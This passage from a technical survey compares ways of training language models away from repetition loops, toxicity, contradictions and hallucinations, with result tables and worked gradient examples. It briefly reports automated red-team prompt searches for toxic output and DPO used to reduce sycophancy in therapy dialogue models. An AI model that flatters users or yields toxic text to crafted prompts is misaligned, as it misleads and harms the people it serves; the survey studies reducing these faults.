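In the human comparisons, which used beam search, the model with both penalties beat the ordinary model 82% of the time. The sequence-level model beat it 71% of the time and the token-level model 57%, though the token-level result, 17 wins to 13, could be chance. Adding the sequence-level stage to the token-level model clearly helped, as the model with both penalties won 75% of comparisons between the two. It is less certain that the token-level stage helps. The model with both penalties beat the sequence-level model 38 to 27, which could also be chance, but it lost to real Wikipedia text 26 to 46, while the sequence-level model tied 30 to 30.

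### The contrastive alternative

*Diverse Keyphrase Generation with Neural Unlikelihood Training* (Bahuleyan and El Asri, 2020) applied the token-level penalty to a model that lists the key phrases of scientific articles, where 27% of the phrases were duplicates. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2020) applied unlikelihood training to dialogue.

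Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object that the penalty depends only on the words to suppress. It raises the probability of every other word, including words that make no sense in the context. If there are several words to suppress, it can even make one of them more likely, because penalizing a likely word raises the probability of all the others.

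Suppose a model has read "lyrics in Spanish, Italian" and the correct next word is "and". In a vocabulary of four words, the model gives "Spanish" a probability of 0.60, "and" 0.20, and "Italian" and "German" 0.10 each. "Spanish" and "Italian" are on the list of words to penalize because they have already appeared. The unlikelihood term alone lowers the logit of "Spanish" by 0.53 but raises that of "Italian" by 0.05. In practice, training also includes the ordinary loss on the correct word, which lowers the logit of "Italian" by 0.10. If the two losses have equal weight, the logit of "Italian" therefore falls slightly. The logit of "German" still rises, because the sum of p/(1−p) over the listed words exceeds one. The objection about irrelevant words therefore holds in real training only at positions where the listed words are likely.

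Jiang and colleagues propose a contrastive token loss that compares the correct word directly with the words to suppress:

L_CT = log( 1 + Σ e^(z_n − z_c) )

Here z_c is the logit of the correct word, z_n is the logit of a word to suppress, and the sum runs over the list. The loss raises z_c and lowers each z_n, and it gives no direct push to any other logit. With one word on the list, it is identical to the DPO loss for one-token answers with β at 1 and no reference model. Like DPO, it fades as the gap between the two words grows. Jiang and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss. In the example, one step of size one has these effects:

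| | and | Spanish | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary loss alone | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| With unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

They tested the losses by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 for 50,000 updates. The contrastive list contained the previous 60 words rather than all the earlier text. They applied the loss to only the first 150 positions of each passage because perplexity got much worse when they used longer stretches.

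| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Perplexity, 512-token texts | Perplexity, 50-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.509 | 18.01 | 25.95 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.339 | 18.93 | 26.63 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 0.144 | 18.88 | 27.41 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.008 | 18.72 | 64.01 |
| Human text | 0.011 | | |

The contrastive model repeated itself about as little as people do, although it was trained only on dataset text. A strong enough token-level penalty can therefore prevent most loops without training on generated text. The last column suggests a drawback, since the model's perplexity on short texts is high. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the text lengths used in training and testing, but the mismatch raised perplexity far less for unlikelihood training. More likely, the contrastive loss damages predictions near the start of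 a text, where it is applied, and averaging over 512 tokens hides most of the damage.

Crowd workers compared only pairs in which neither text was very repetitive. They preferred the contrastive model to the one with both unlikelihood stages by 48% to 43%, which is not a significant difference, and they preferred real Wikipedia text to the contrastive model by 67% to 27%. So the contrastive loss made loops rarer but didn't noticeably improve text without them.

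Jiang and colleagues also found that sequence-level unlikelihood can make a model incoherent. At the learning rate they used for the other methods, the model repeated less but drifted into strings of unrelated words, including "blind" several times in a row. Late in the text, it consistently gave the chosen word barely more probability than the alternatives. One of these garbled passages had the same rate of single-word repetition, 0.22, as a fluent passage from the contrastive model, so that rate alone would not have revealed the problem. They lowered the learning rate tenfold to prevent this incoherence.

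### One score for the whole continuation

*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) tested a penalty that is sequence-level in the stricter sense. The model writes a continuation by greedy decoding and receives a reward of one minus its share of repeated 4-grams. Training makes every token in the continuation more likely if the reward is above the batch average and less likely if it is below. This also lowers the probability of harmless words in repetitive texts, but those words occur in good texts too, so the increases and decreases partly cancel over many continuations. They cancel less for loops, which occur mainly in texts with low rewards.

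This allows a fairly close comparison with the sequence-level unlikelihood of Welleck and colleagues, because both methods penalise greedy continuations that the model has just written. Lagutin and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, with a quarter of the updates directed at repetition. With greedy decoding, repetition was 0.055 after unlikelihood training and 0.022 with the best setting of the single reward, at almost the same perplexity. When the model instead sampled from its three most probable tokens, unlikelihood did better, with 0.011 against 0.019 for the reward. Using both gave 0.008 with either decoding method. The unit of the score therefore mattered less here than the source of the text had in 2019. The methods also differ in that the reward reinforces good continuations, while unlikelihood only penalises.

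The size of the contrastive loss's lead is also doubtful, because the reduced learning rate probably weakened the unlikelihood baseline. Jiang and colleagues measured repetition of 0.144 with sequence-level unlikelihood, more than twice what Lagutin and colleagues found with the same model and dataset.

To make the reward more precise, Lagutin and colleagues then scored each token separately, according to whether its n-gram was new or would appear again later. This worked less well than one reward for the whole text, at least with the reinforcement learning methods they tried.

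### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest that the training text is partly responsible because it is full of backtracking. These loops are also harder to detect because a model may repeat the same argument in different words. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, note that such loops escape standard deduplication methods based on repeated n-grams.

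Unlikelihood training is still used against repetition loops. He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, studied Qwen3 models trained by self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that can see the correct solution. After this training, 7.55% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to competition mathematics problems ran into the length limit, often because of a loop. The researchers collected passages that the original model had repeated at least three times and applied the unlikelihood loss to up to 256 tokens of the third occurrence. They left the preceding text unchanged, so the penalty applied only after the passage had already appeared twice.

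Adding this loss reduced the share of answers that hit the limit to 2.92%. Accuracy rose only from 22.99% to 23.66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model evidently could not solve many of the problems it had been looping on. A second loss, which taught the model when to stop and when to continue, raised accuracy to 26.34% on its own and to 27.82% when combined with the unlikelihood loss.

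He et al. also varied the source of the penalised text. With loops from the original model, 4.77% of answers hit the limit, compared with 3.50% when the loops came from a model that had already been through self-distillation. Accuracy was also slightly higher in the second case. Both losses and the procedure stayed the same, so the result supports the older finding that a penalty works better on the model's current faults. Selecting examples with a language model that looked for repeated meaning worked about as well, at 3.26%.

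A narrower method penalises a single token per loop. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), a program finds the first token of the first repetition, often an ordinary word such as "the", "So" or "Wait". Training then raises the probability, relative to this token, of up to twenty alternatives to which the model already assigned a reasonable probability. A further term keeps the logits for the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values. Penalising one token can be enough because each repetition makes the next more probable, so a model that avoids the first may never enter the loop. The share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's own 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Test scores rose in both models, whereas He and colleagues found that accuracy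 barely changed with unlikelihood training alone.

Liquid AI stops training when only about 35% of the alternatives outrank the penalised token, because longer training damaged the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, which then require a second round.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, applied the same recipe to six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. It reports that the average loop rate on new prompts fell from 13.8% to 1.2%. The smallest model improved most, from 31.1% to 1.2%, and the largest went from 5.4% to 1.9%. The same program found the training examples and counted these loops. It looks for exact repetition, so it would have missed a model that had learned to repeat itself in varied wording. The 7-billion-parameter model also gained about two points on Arabic benchmarks,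 which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

The Jais 3 models then went through reinforcement learning, in which the reward for following instructions includes a penalty for repetition anywhere in the answer. The average loop rate fell again, to 0.6%, but the penalty may not be the cause. It covers only the text after the chain of thought, and a model that loops while reasoning gets no reward anyway because it never produces an answer.

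Whole-answer training can also cause loops. *TD-DPO* (2026) reports that using DPO to make dialogue models for autism therapy less sycophantic also made them more prone to repeating themselves, and the probability of the token that ends an answer collapsed. Rejected answers normally end with that token too, so penalising the whole answer also lowers the token's probability. A version of DPO that weights tokens differently kept this probability close to its level before DPO. He and colleagues avoid the problem more simply, by leaving the tokens that end an answer out of the passages they penalise.

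## Toxic and contradictory text

A program can find a repeated phrase by comparing strings, but toxicity and contradiction depend on meaning. For example, the reply "I love running" is contradictory if the speaker has just said that they dislike running, even though no single word in it is at fault. Researchers usually have a label for a whole sentence or reply, and they must decide how to use it to raise or lower the probabilities of individual tokens.

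### Penalising every word of a bad reply

Li, Roller and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of a contradictory reply in their dialogue experiments. Their labels came from Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from conversations in which each speaker plays a character. Crowdworkers had summarised each sentence as a relation, roughly "I, like, running". Comparing the relations of two sentences shows whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. Li and colleagues trained a dialogue model with the ordinary loss on the acceptable pairs and with unlikelihood on about 110,000 contradictory ones. The table gives the perplexity of each kind of reply.

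| Training | Follows | Neutral | Contradicts | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 8.5 | 36.7 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| With unlikelihood | 9.1 | 39.4 | 248.9 | 11.9 |

The model with ordinary training gave contradictions a higher probability than neutral replies, probably because a contradiction reuses many words of the sentence it contradicts. Given one neutral and one contradictory reply, this model ranked the neutral one higher only 18% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained with the penalty. The penalty had a smaller effect when the model was given an entire conversation first, raising the perplexity of contradictions from 35.9 to 63.5 and that of ordinary conversation from 11.4 to 11.8.

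The penalty's effect depended on meaning. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker had said that they did not like running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after a speaker had said that they did. This is probably because words such as "I" occur in both good and bad replies, so training raises and lowers their probability by amounts that largely cancel. To lower both losses, the model has to make the probability of "love" depend on the earlier sentence, which would make the good replies as important as the penalty.

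Some acceptable replies also became less likely. The perplexity of the dataset's pairs with matching relations from different conversations rose from 17.5 to 26.6. The baseline never trained on the acceptable Dialogue NLI pairs, which may account for part of the gain. The tests also measured the probabilities of given sentences, so they don't show how often the model contradicts itself when it writes.

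Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) did measure this in *The CRINGE Loss*, using a classifier to judge what the models wrote. They also proposed a loss that contrasts each token of a bad reply with a likely alternative.

CRINGE has the same form as the contrastive loss of Jiang and colleagues with one word on the list, but that loss requires the correct next word, and a bad reply has none. In its place, CRINGE uses a token drawn from the model's most probable other tokens at that position, according to their probabilities.

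The suggested token may be no better than the original. Suppose a model has written "You are an" and gives "idiot" a probability of 0.5, "imbecile" 0.3 and "angel" 0.2. If the program draws "angel", the loss lowers the logit of "idiot" by 0.71 and raises that of "angel" by the same amount. But three times out of five the program draws "imbecile", and the loss raises the logit of that word by 0.63 instead. Unlikelihood has the same weakness, since it raises the logit of "imbecile" by 0.3 and that of "angel" by 0.2.

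Adolphs and colleagues add a second round that can correct this. The trained model answers the training prompts again, a classifier labels its answers, and training repeats with these answers included. If the model has switched to "imbecile", that reply becomes a bad example.

The losses were compared on a dialogue model with 400 million parameters. Each method started from the same model and the same labelled replies, and its settings were tuned.

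| Training | Safe replies | Consistent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE both penalise every token of the same replies, so the difference between their results comes from the shape of the loss. Further rounds add training and also change the source of the text, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of either change. The same classifier labelled the new replies for safety and graded the test, which favours repeated training, although a separate toxicity scorer gave similar results.

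Neither loss noticeably hurt ordinary conversation, as measured by word overlap with human replies. Some of the safe replies were evasive. The CRINGE model answered one insult by offering sympathy and then asking whether the user had any pets. In another experiment, with human ratings of general conversation, repeated training lowered word overlap on unfamiliar topics from 18.4 to 17.8, compared with 18.5 for unlikelihood training. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

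### Scoring sentences during pretraining

All these methods correct a model that has already learned to write bad text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead used the labels from the start of pretraining. Automatic tools scored each sentence for toxicity or personal information, or each line of Python code for violations of a style guide. Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, with the learning rate and batch size tuned for each method.

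They compared five ways to use the scores. Unlikelihood penalised every token in any sentence that scored worse than a threshold. Filtering discarded documents with a poor average score and repeated the rest to make up the number of tokens. Conditional training put a good or bad marker before each sentence, so the model learned from both kinds, and at test time it wrote after the good marker. Reward-weighted regression multiplied the ordinary loss on each sentence by a weight that grew exponentially with the sentence's score. Advantage-weighted regression did the same, but first subtracted the score the model expected at each token from the sentence's score.

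Conditional training gave the best balance overall. The average toxicity of its text was 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood also greatly reduced toxicity, but only slightly reduced personal information and style violations.

Korbak and colleagues measured capability by fine-tuning each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table shows the average scores of the models they had pretrained to avoid each fault.

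| Pretraining | Toxicity | Personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

GLUE tests what a model has learned about language, not how well it writes, and the methods ranked differently on other measures. When the fault was personal information or code style, filtering left the models' predictions furthest from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model. After toxicity training, models trained with unlikelihood predicted the last word of a passage with very low accuracy. Unlikelihood also scored lowest of any method on programming problems.

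The low threshold probably explains some of the harm that unlikelihood training did to the model in the toxicity experiment. Korbak and colleagues chose to penalise every sentence that the classifier rated more than 0.078% likely to be toxic. These must have included many harmless sentences, and the loss lowered the probability of every word in them.

Unlikelihood training may also have made it unusually hard to get toxic text from the model. In ten rounds of attacks, another language model searched for prompts that would do so. The most effective prompt produced an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the one with conditional training and 0.008 from the one with unlikelihood training. For personal information, however, unlikelihood training was the least robust method, possibly because toxic sentences share a fairly small vocabulary, which a token penalty can make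 rare everywhere, while names and phone numbers vary much more.

The experiments also offer some evidence about unit size, since conditional training worked substantially better with a marker before each sentence than with one before each document. It also worked better throughout pretraining than as a later correction. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

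Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested whether a penalty is necessary. They took Reddit posts that a toxicity filter had rejected and added them to the last four billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining. One version of the model was trained with no loss on the tokens of toxic sentences, so it was never trained to write them, and the other was trained with the unlikelihood loss on those tokens. Both versions still read the toxic sentences as context for the text that followed. Both recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and generated much less of it.

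The penalty did more damage on harmless Reddit posts, where perplexity was 17.91 with unlikelihood and 17.14 with no loss on the toxic sentences. Perplexity on general text was the same. However, the two methods were applied to different sets of sentences. The version without a penalty skipped everything with a toxicity score above 0.0001, about 115 million tokens, while unlikelihood covered only sentences scoring above 0.99, which contained 34 million tokens. Wang and colleagues had found that penalising the doubtful sentences too made the model slightly worse, which supports the suspicion about Korbak and colleagues' low threshold.

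In a second experiment, the model learned facts about invented authors but was not trained to write their names. Names appeared in 34.3% of answers after ordinary training, 4.1% when the names were left out of the loss, and 1.5% with an unlikelihood penalty on them. Most of the reduction therefore came from leaving the names out of the loss. Fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8% without the penalty and to 22.3% with it.

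### A reward for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether rewarding a model after each sentence works better than rewarding it once for the whole text. They trained GPT-2 large with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to continue prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. An automatic scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity with it included.

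Suppose a continuation has three sentences and its toxicity is 0.1 after the first, 0.7 after the second and 0.7 after the third. If the score starts at zero, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0, so the largest penalty falls on the second sentence, where most of the toxicity was added. A single reward gives the model 0.3 at the end, which doesn't show which sentence caused the problem. The sentence rewards add up to −0.7. For every continuation, their sum is one less than the single reward, so the two methods rank finished texts identically.

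| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per continuation | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over prompts and three training runs. Perplexity was measured with a larger GPT-2. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity more, and faster during training, and almost entirely avoided the loss of fluency, although the continuations had at most 48 tokens and so contained few sentences. This is the best controlled of these comparisons because the starting model, the scorer and the algorithm were the same. For repetition, Lagutin and colleagues had found that scoring each token worked less well than one reward for the whole text, so a smaller unit doesn't always help.

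Wu and colleagues also used finer labels to train a model to answer questions from reference passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore rewarded factual accuracy for each sentence, relevance for each part of a sentence, and completeness for the whole answer.

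Labels on whole answers were less reliable. A model trained to predict which of two answers people preferred was right only 57.2% of the time, while one trained to predict which answer left out less information was right 70.9% of the time. Collecting detailed labels took no longer than collecting preferences, about six minutes per question. In the final comparison, people preferred the model trained with detailed rewards in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on overall preferences in 24.5%. With 200 questions, that difference could be due to chance. The two models also received feedback on different kinds of error, so the amount of text each label covered is not the only possible cause.

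### Labels on the words at fault

The case for penalizing small units is stronger for text that misstates its source, often called a hallucination, because most of the answer is usually right. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions against the documents it had read. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were wrong. Yet when the model answered the same question eight times, at least one answer contained an error in 94.7% of cases. A penalty on the whole of every flawed answer would therefore apply often and mostly make correct text less likely.

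BALTO is a reinforcement learning method that tries to avoid this. A language model extracts the factual claims from each answer, checks them against the source and finds the smallest part of each false claim that makes it false. If an answer wrongly states that revenue fell by 11.4% in 2024, training penalises only "11.4%". Each wrong token gets a weight of −1. The tokens of correct claims split an equal positive total, so with three wrong tokens and sixty correct ones, each correct token gets 0.05. All other tokens get zero.

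The positive weights are there because a penalty alone could teach the model to write shorter answers with fewer facts. A fixed reward for every correct token could encourage padding, so an answer with no errors gets no weights.

The method was more faithful to the source than every competing training method with both models and on all three benchmarks tested. It beat the best competitor by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Some competitors used whole-answer rewards and others used token rewards, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the unit being rewarded.

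Li, Guo and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their updates are less noisy than whole-answer updates if the answer's length in tokens is more than four times the average squared number of wrong tokens. At an error rate of 2.77%, this guarantee holds only for answers shorter than about 325 tokens, though longer answers may still benefit.

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares different losses on the same labels. GPT-4o marked the unfaithful parts of summaries by four language models. In one example, a man asks for a shop's address, but the summary states that he gave it. The researchers then fine-tuned these models, using the ordinary loss on faithful summaries and either gradient ascent or unlikelihood on the marked words. GPT-4o rated the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B's conversation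 summaries at 4.58 after training on faithful summaries alone, 4.64 with gradient ascent and 4.75 with unlikelihood.

Gradient ascent worked only when the bad examples had about 1% of the total weight, and larger weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood still helped when the bad examples had 70% of the weight. This fits the expectation that a saturated loss is safest once someone has found the words at fault. GPT-4o both marked the errors and graded the results, so the kinds of error it misses could affect both steps, but a separate automatic measure of faithfulness also improved. Huang and colleagues did not try DPO or a penalty on entire summaries, so their result concerns which loss to use, not how much text to penalize at once.

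A third method fine-tunes a copy of the model on unfaithful summaries and subtracts a share of the resulting weight changes from the original model. It did slightly better than unlikelihood on the two larger models, scoring 4.76 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Preference training can use sentence labels too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a version of DPO that ignores correct sentences in the rejected answer and incorrect ones in the preferred answer. It made models more factual on questions both similar to and different from those used in training. Adding topics to the training data helped more than adding questions.

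For models that describe images, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that adding 6,000 sentence-level examples to about 4,400 whole-answer examples reduced mentions of objects that were not in the picture. The training settings stayed the same, but the amount of data more than doubled, so the gain could come from the extra data rather than from the sentence-level labels.

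The choice between tokens and whole sequences also matters for methods that alter the network's internal representations instead of its output probabilities. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model against a classifier meant to distinguish toxic from harmless text using these representations. The classifier processes each token separately, because one that used only a summary of the whole text could miss toxic information at a few positions. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the reference model's.

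## Refusals, rewritten answers and training on accepted samples

A penalty lowers the probability of bad text, but what replaces it depends on the model's other preferences. Developers can instead train the model on good answers. They usually get these by having the model write several answers and keeping the acceptable ones, by rewriting a bad answer, or by using a standard refusal. All three methods train on whole answers.

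### Training on accepted samples

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection sampling for mathematics problems. The model generates several answers to each problem, a program discards the incorrect ones, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary loss. The updated model then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats. To suppress insults, a developer would replace the correctness check with a toxicity classifier. Korbak and colleagues filtered pretraining documents in a similar way.

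Training only on accepted samples leaves out any prompt whose samples are all rejected. Suppose a model is rude in 90% of its replies to a prompt. If it writes four replies per round, all four are rude about 66% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to that round of training. For a prompt that gets a rude reply 10% of the time, this happens once in ten thousand rounds. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes the resulting bias towards easy prompts. When the goal is to suppress a behaviour, the model gets the least training on the prompts that most often trigger it.

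Rejection sampling nevertheless works well on mathematics. Xiong and colleagues used it to raise the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. A refined version, which limits the size of each update and corrects for the samples having come from a slightly older copy of the model, reached 56.1%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also makes incorrect answers less likely, reached 56.3%. Rejection sampling learned faster at first, but the model's answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

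Penalising wrong answers did not always help. On a smaller Llama model, a simpler reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones reached 24.2%, compared with 27.6% for refined rejection sampling. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the final answer is too coarse a basis for a penalty, because a wrong solution may contain many correct steps. They also found that training on problems where every sampled answer was wrong could do serious harm.

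### Good samples only or bad samples only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of this training separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 problems. One version of the model was trained only to make its correct answers more likely, and another only to make its incorrect answers less likely. The task was reasoning, but suppression methods involve the same choice between reinforcing good answers and penalizing bad ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

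| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on only the correct answers improved first-attempt accuracy by about as much as training on only the incorrect ones. But training on correct answers reduced diversity so much that the model failed 8.8% of the MATH problems in all 256 attempts, compared with 3.1% before training. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell quickly when it trained on correct answers but stayed close to its original level when it trained on incorrect ones.

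This difference is surprising because the two objectives are equivalent. One maximises the total probability of correct answers and the other minimises that of incorrect ones. The two totals add up to one, so the exact gradients are the same. The different results must come from how training estimates and follows this gradient, using only eight answers per problem and taking several steps before sampling again.

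A small example shows how sampling can matter. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.5, solves it with a diagram with probability 0.2, and gets it wrong with probability 0.3. For simplicity, each outcome is a single token. With a step size of one, training on one sampled answer changes the logits as follows.

| Sampled answer | Algebra | Diagram | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
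| Algebra, made more likely | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Diagram, made more likely | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Wrong, made less likely | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

Averaged over how often the model gives each answer, both kinds of training change the logits by +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21. A step on a wrong answer raises both correct methods. But each step on a correct answer suppresses the other correct method, so if the model uses algebra several times in a row by chance, algebra becomes more likely and the diagram may disappear. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes similar self-reinforcement as one proposed explanation for the loss of diversity in reasoning models.

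Zhu and colleagues add that the penalty barely changes tokens the model is almost certain of, because the downward push shrinks as the probability approaches one. This protects ordinary grammar in wrong answers. Unlikelihood, by contrast, pushes hardest on such tokens.

They got the best balance by training on both correct and incorrect answers but giving the correct ones a tenth of the weight. The resulting model solved 76.6% of MATH problems on the first attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), however, found in its experiments that penalizing incorrect answers alone eventually damaged reasoning, as did training only on correct ones.

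Training on bad samples alone also depends on the model already being able to produce good answers. Here the original model could solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so much of the probability taken from wrong answers could go to right ones. When the fault is rudeness or a memorised fact, the next most likely answer may be just as rude or state the same fact in different words. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that such training specifies what to avoid but not where the probability should go.

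However, the same paper gives a good reason to use bad samples: some checks can prove failure but not success. For example, a match on a list of banned insults shows that an answer is rude, but an answer without a match may still be rude in words that the list leaves out. Rejection sampling would accept such an answer and make it more likely.

### Rewriting the bad answer

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, wanted a chatbot to avoid any subject that its instructions ruled out. For example, an assistant for applicants to British universities might be instructed not to discuss American ones. Models at the time often failed to follow such instructions, and naming the forbidden subject could even make a model more likely to mention it. The title refers to how hard it is for people not to think of a pink elephant when told not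 to.

GPT-4 generated about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. For each pair, StableBeluga2-70B, an openly available model, wrote conversations that began with the permitted subject and ended with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden one. It then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to return to the permitted subject. The researchers removed conversations where the forbidden subject came up too early or was still present after the rewrite. The full dataset contained 162,000 conversations.

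They trained two models with DPO, using the original reply as the rejected answer and the rewrite as the preferred one. They call this Direct Principle Feedback because the rewrite applies a stated principle directly, without anyone ranking finished answers. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject in test conversations designed to elicit it.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid it |
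|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

GPT-4 judged the replies, counting indirect mentions too, and agreed with two human annotators on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample. Without the instruction, the models mentioned these subjects as often as they had before training, so they had learned to follow the instruction rather than to always avoid the subjects. General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, the smaller model went from 5.19 to 5.28 and the larger from 6.28 to 6.09.

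None of the test pairs appeared in training, so avoidance extended to new pairs of subjects. Lowering the probability of particular names could not have produced this. But the test was fairly close to the training data, because the same procedure produced both. The researchers also split the data by pair, not by subject, so a subject in the test may have appeared in training with a different rival. They left whole categories of subjects, and instructions that forbid two subjects at once, to future work. They also didn't try a token penalty, so the experiment can't show whether token-level or sequence-level training works better.

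The problem persists in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested it with 2,500 prompts, such as a question about the capital of France with an instruction not to say "Paris", and again found that the instruction sometimes made the forbidden word more likely. *Don't Say It!* (2026) studies models playing the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. It forbids words by instructing the model, by blocking tokens during generation, and by altering the model's internal representations.

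A light rewrite also gives a whole-answer loss such as DPO some of the precision of labels on individual words. DPO calculates one coefficient for the whole pair, but where both answers begin with the same words, the upward and downward pushes cancel. Suppose someone rewrites the answer about bread as "The bread needs salt and more water." The pushes on the first four words cancel exactly. At the fifth, training raises the probability of "and" and lowers that of "you", the word that opened the insult. After that the contexts differ, so the pushes on "and more water" cancel only partly. If the preferred answer had begun "Try adding salt", training would have penalised "The bread needs salt" along with the insult.

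In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested light rewrites as a way to improve answers in general. GPT-4-turbo either revised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts or wrote new answers to the same prompts. In both cases, Llama's original answer was the rejected one. The table shows the change in points on a set of hard questions, for the best of 18 checkpoints.

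| Loss | Light rewrites | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | −5.00 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | −1.70 |
| Ordinary loss on preferred answers | +0.65 | +2.45 |

Rewritten answers did better than new ones under both losses that compare two answers, but worse under the ordinary loss, which has no rejected answer to cancel out the shared words. This fits the idea that rewrites help by concentrating training on the words that differ.

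D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed the APO-zero loss to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, with a separate strength for each. This should prevent likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues found that displacement in DPO is worst when the two answers have similar internal representations, as a light rewrite and its original probably do. But APO-zero's advantage over DPO is uncertain. On another version of the same benchmark, training on rewrites raised the score by 5.95 points with APO-zero and 5.05 with DPO.

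### Refusals that spread too far

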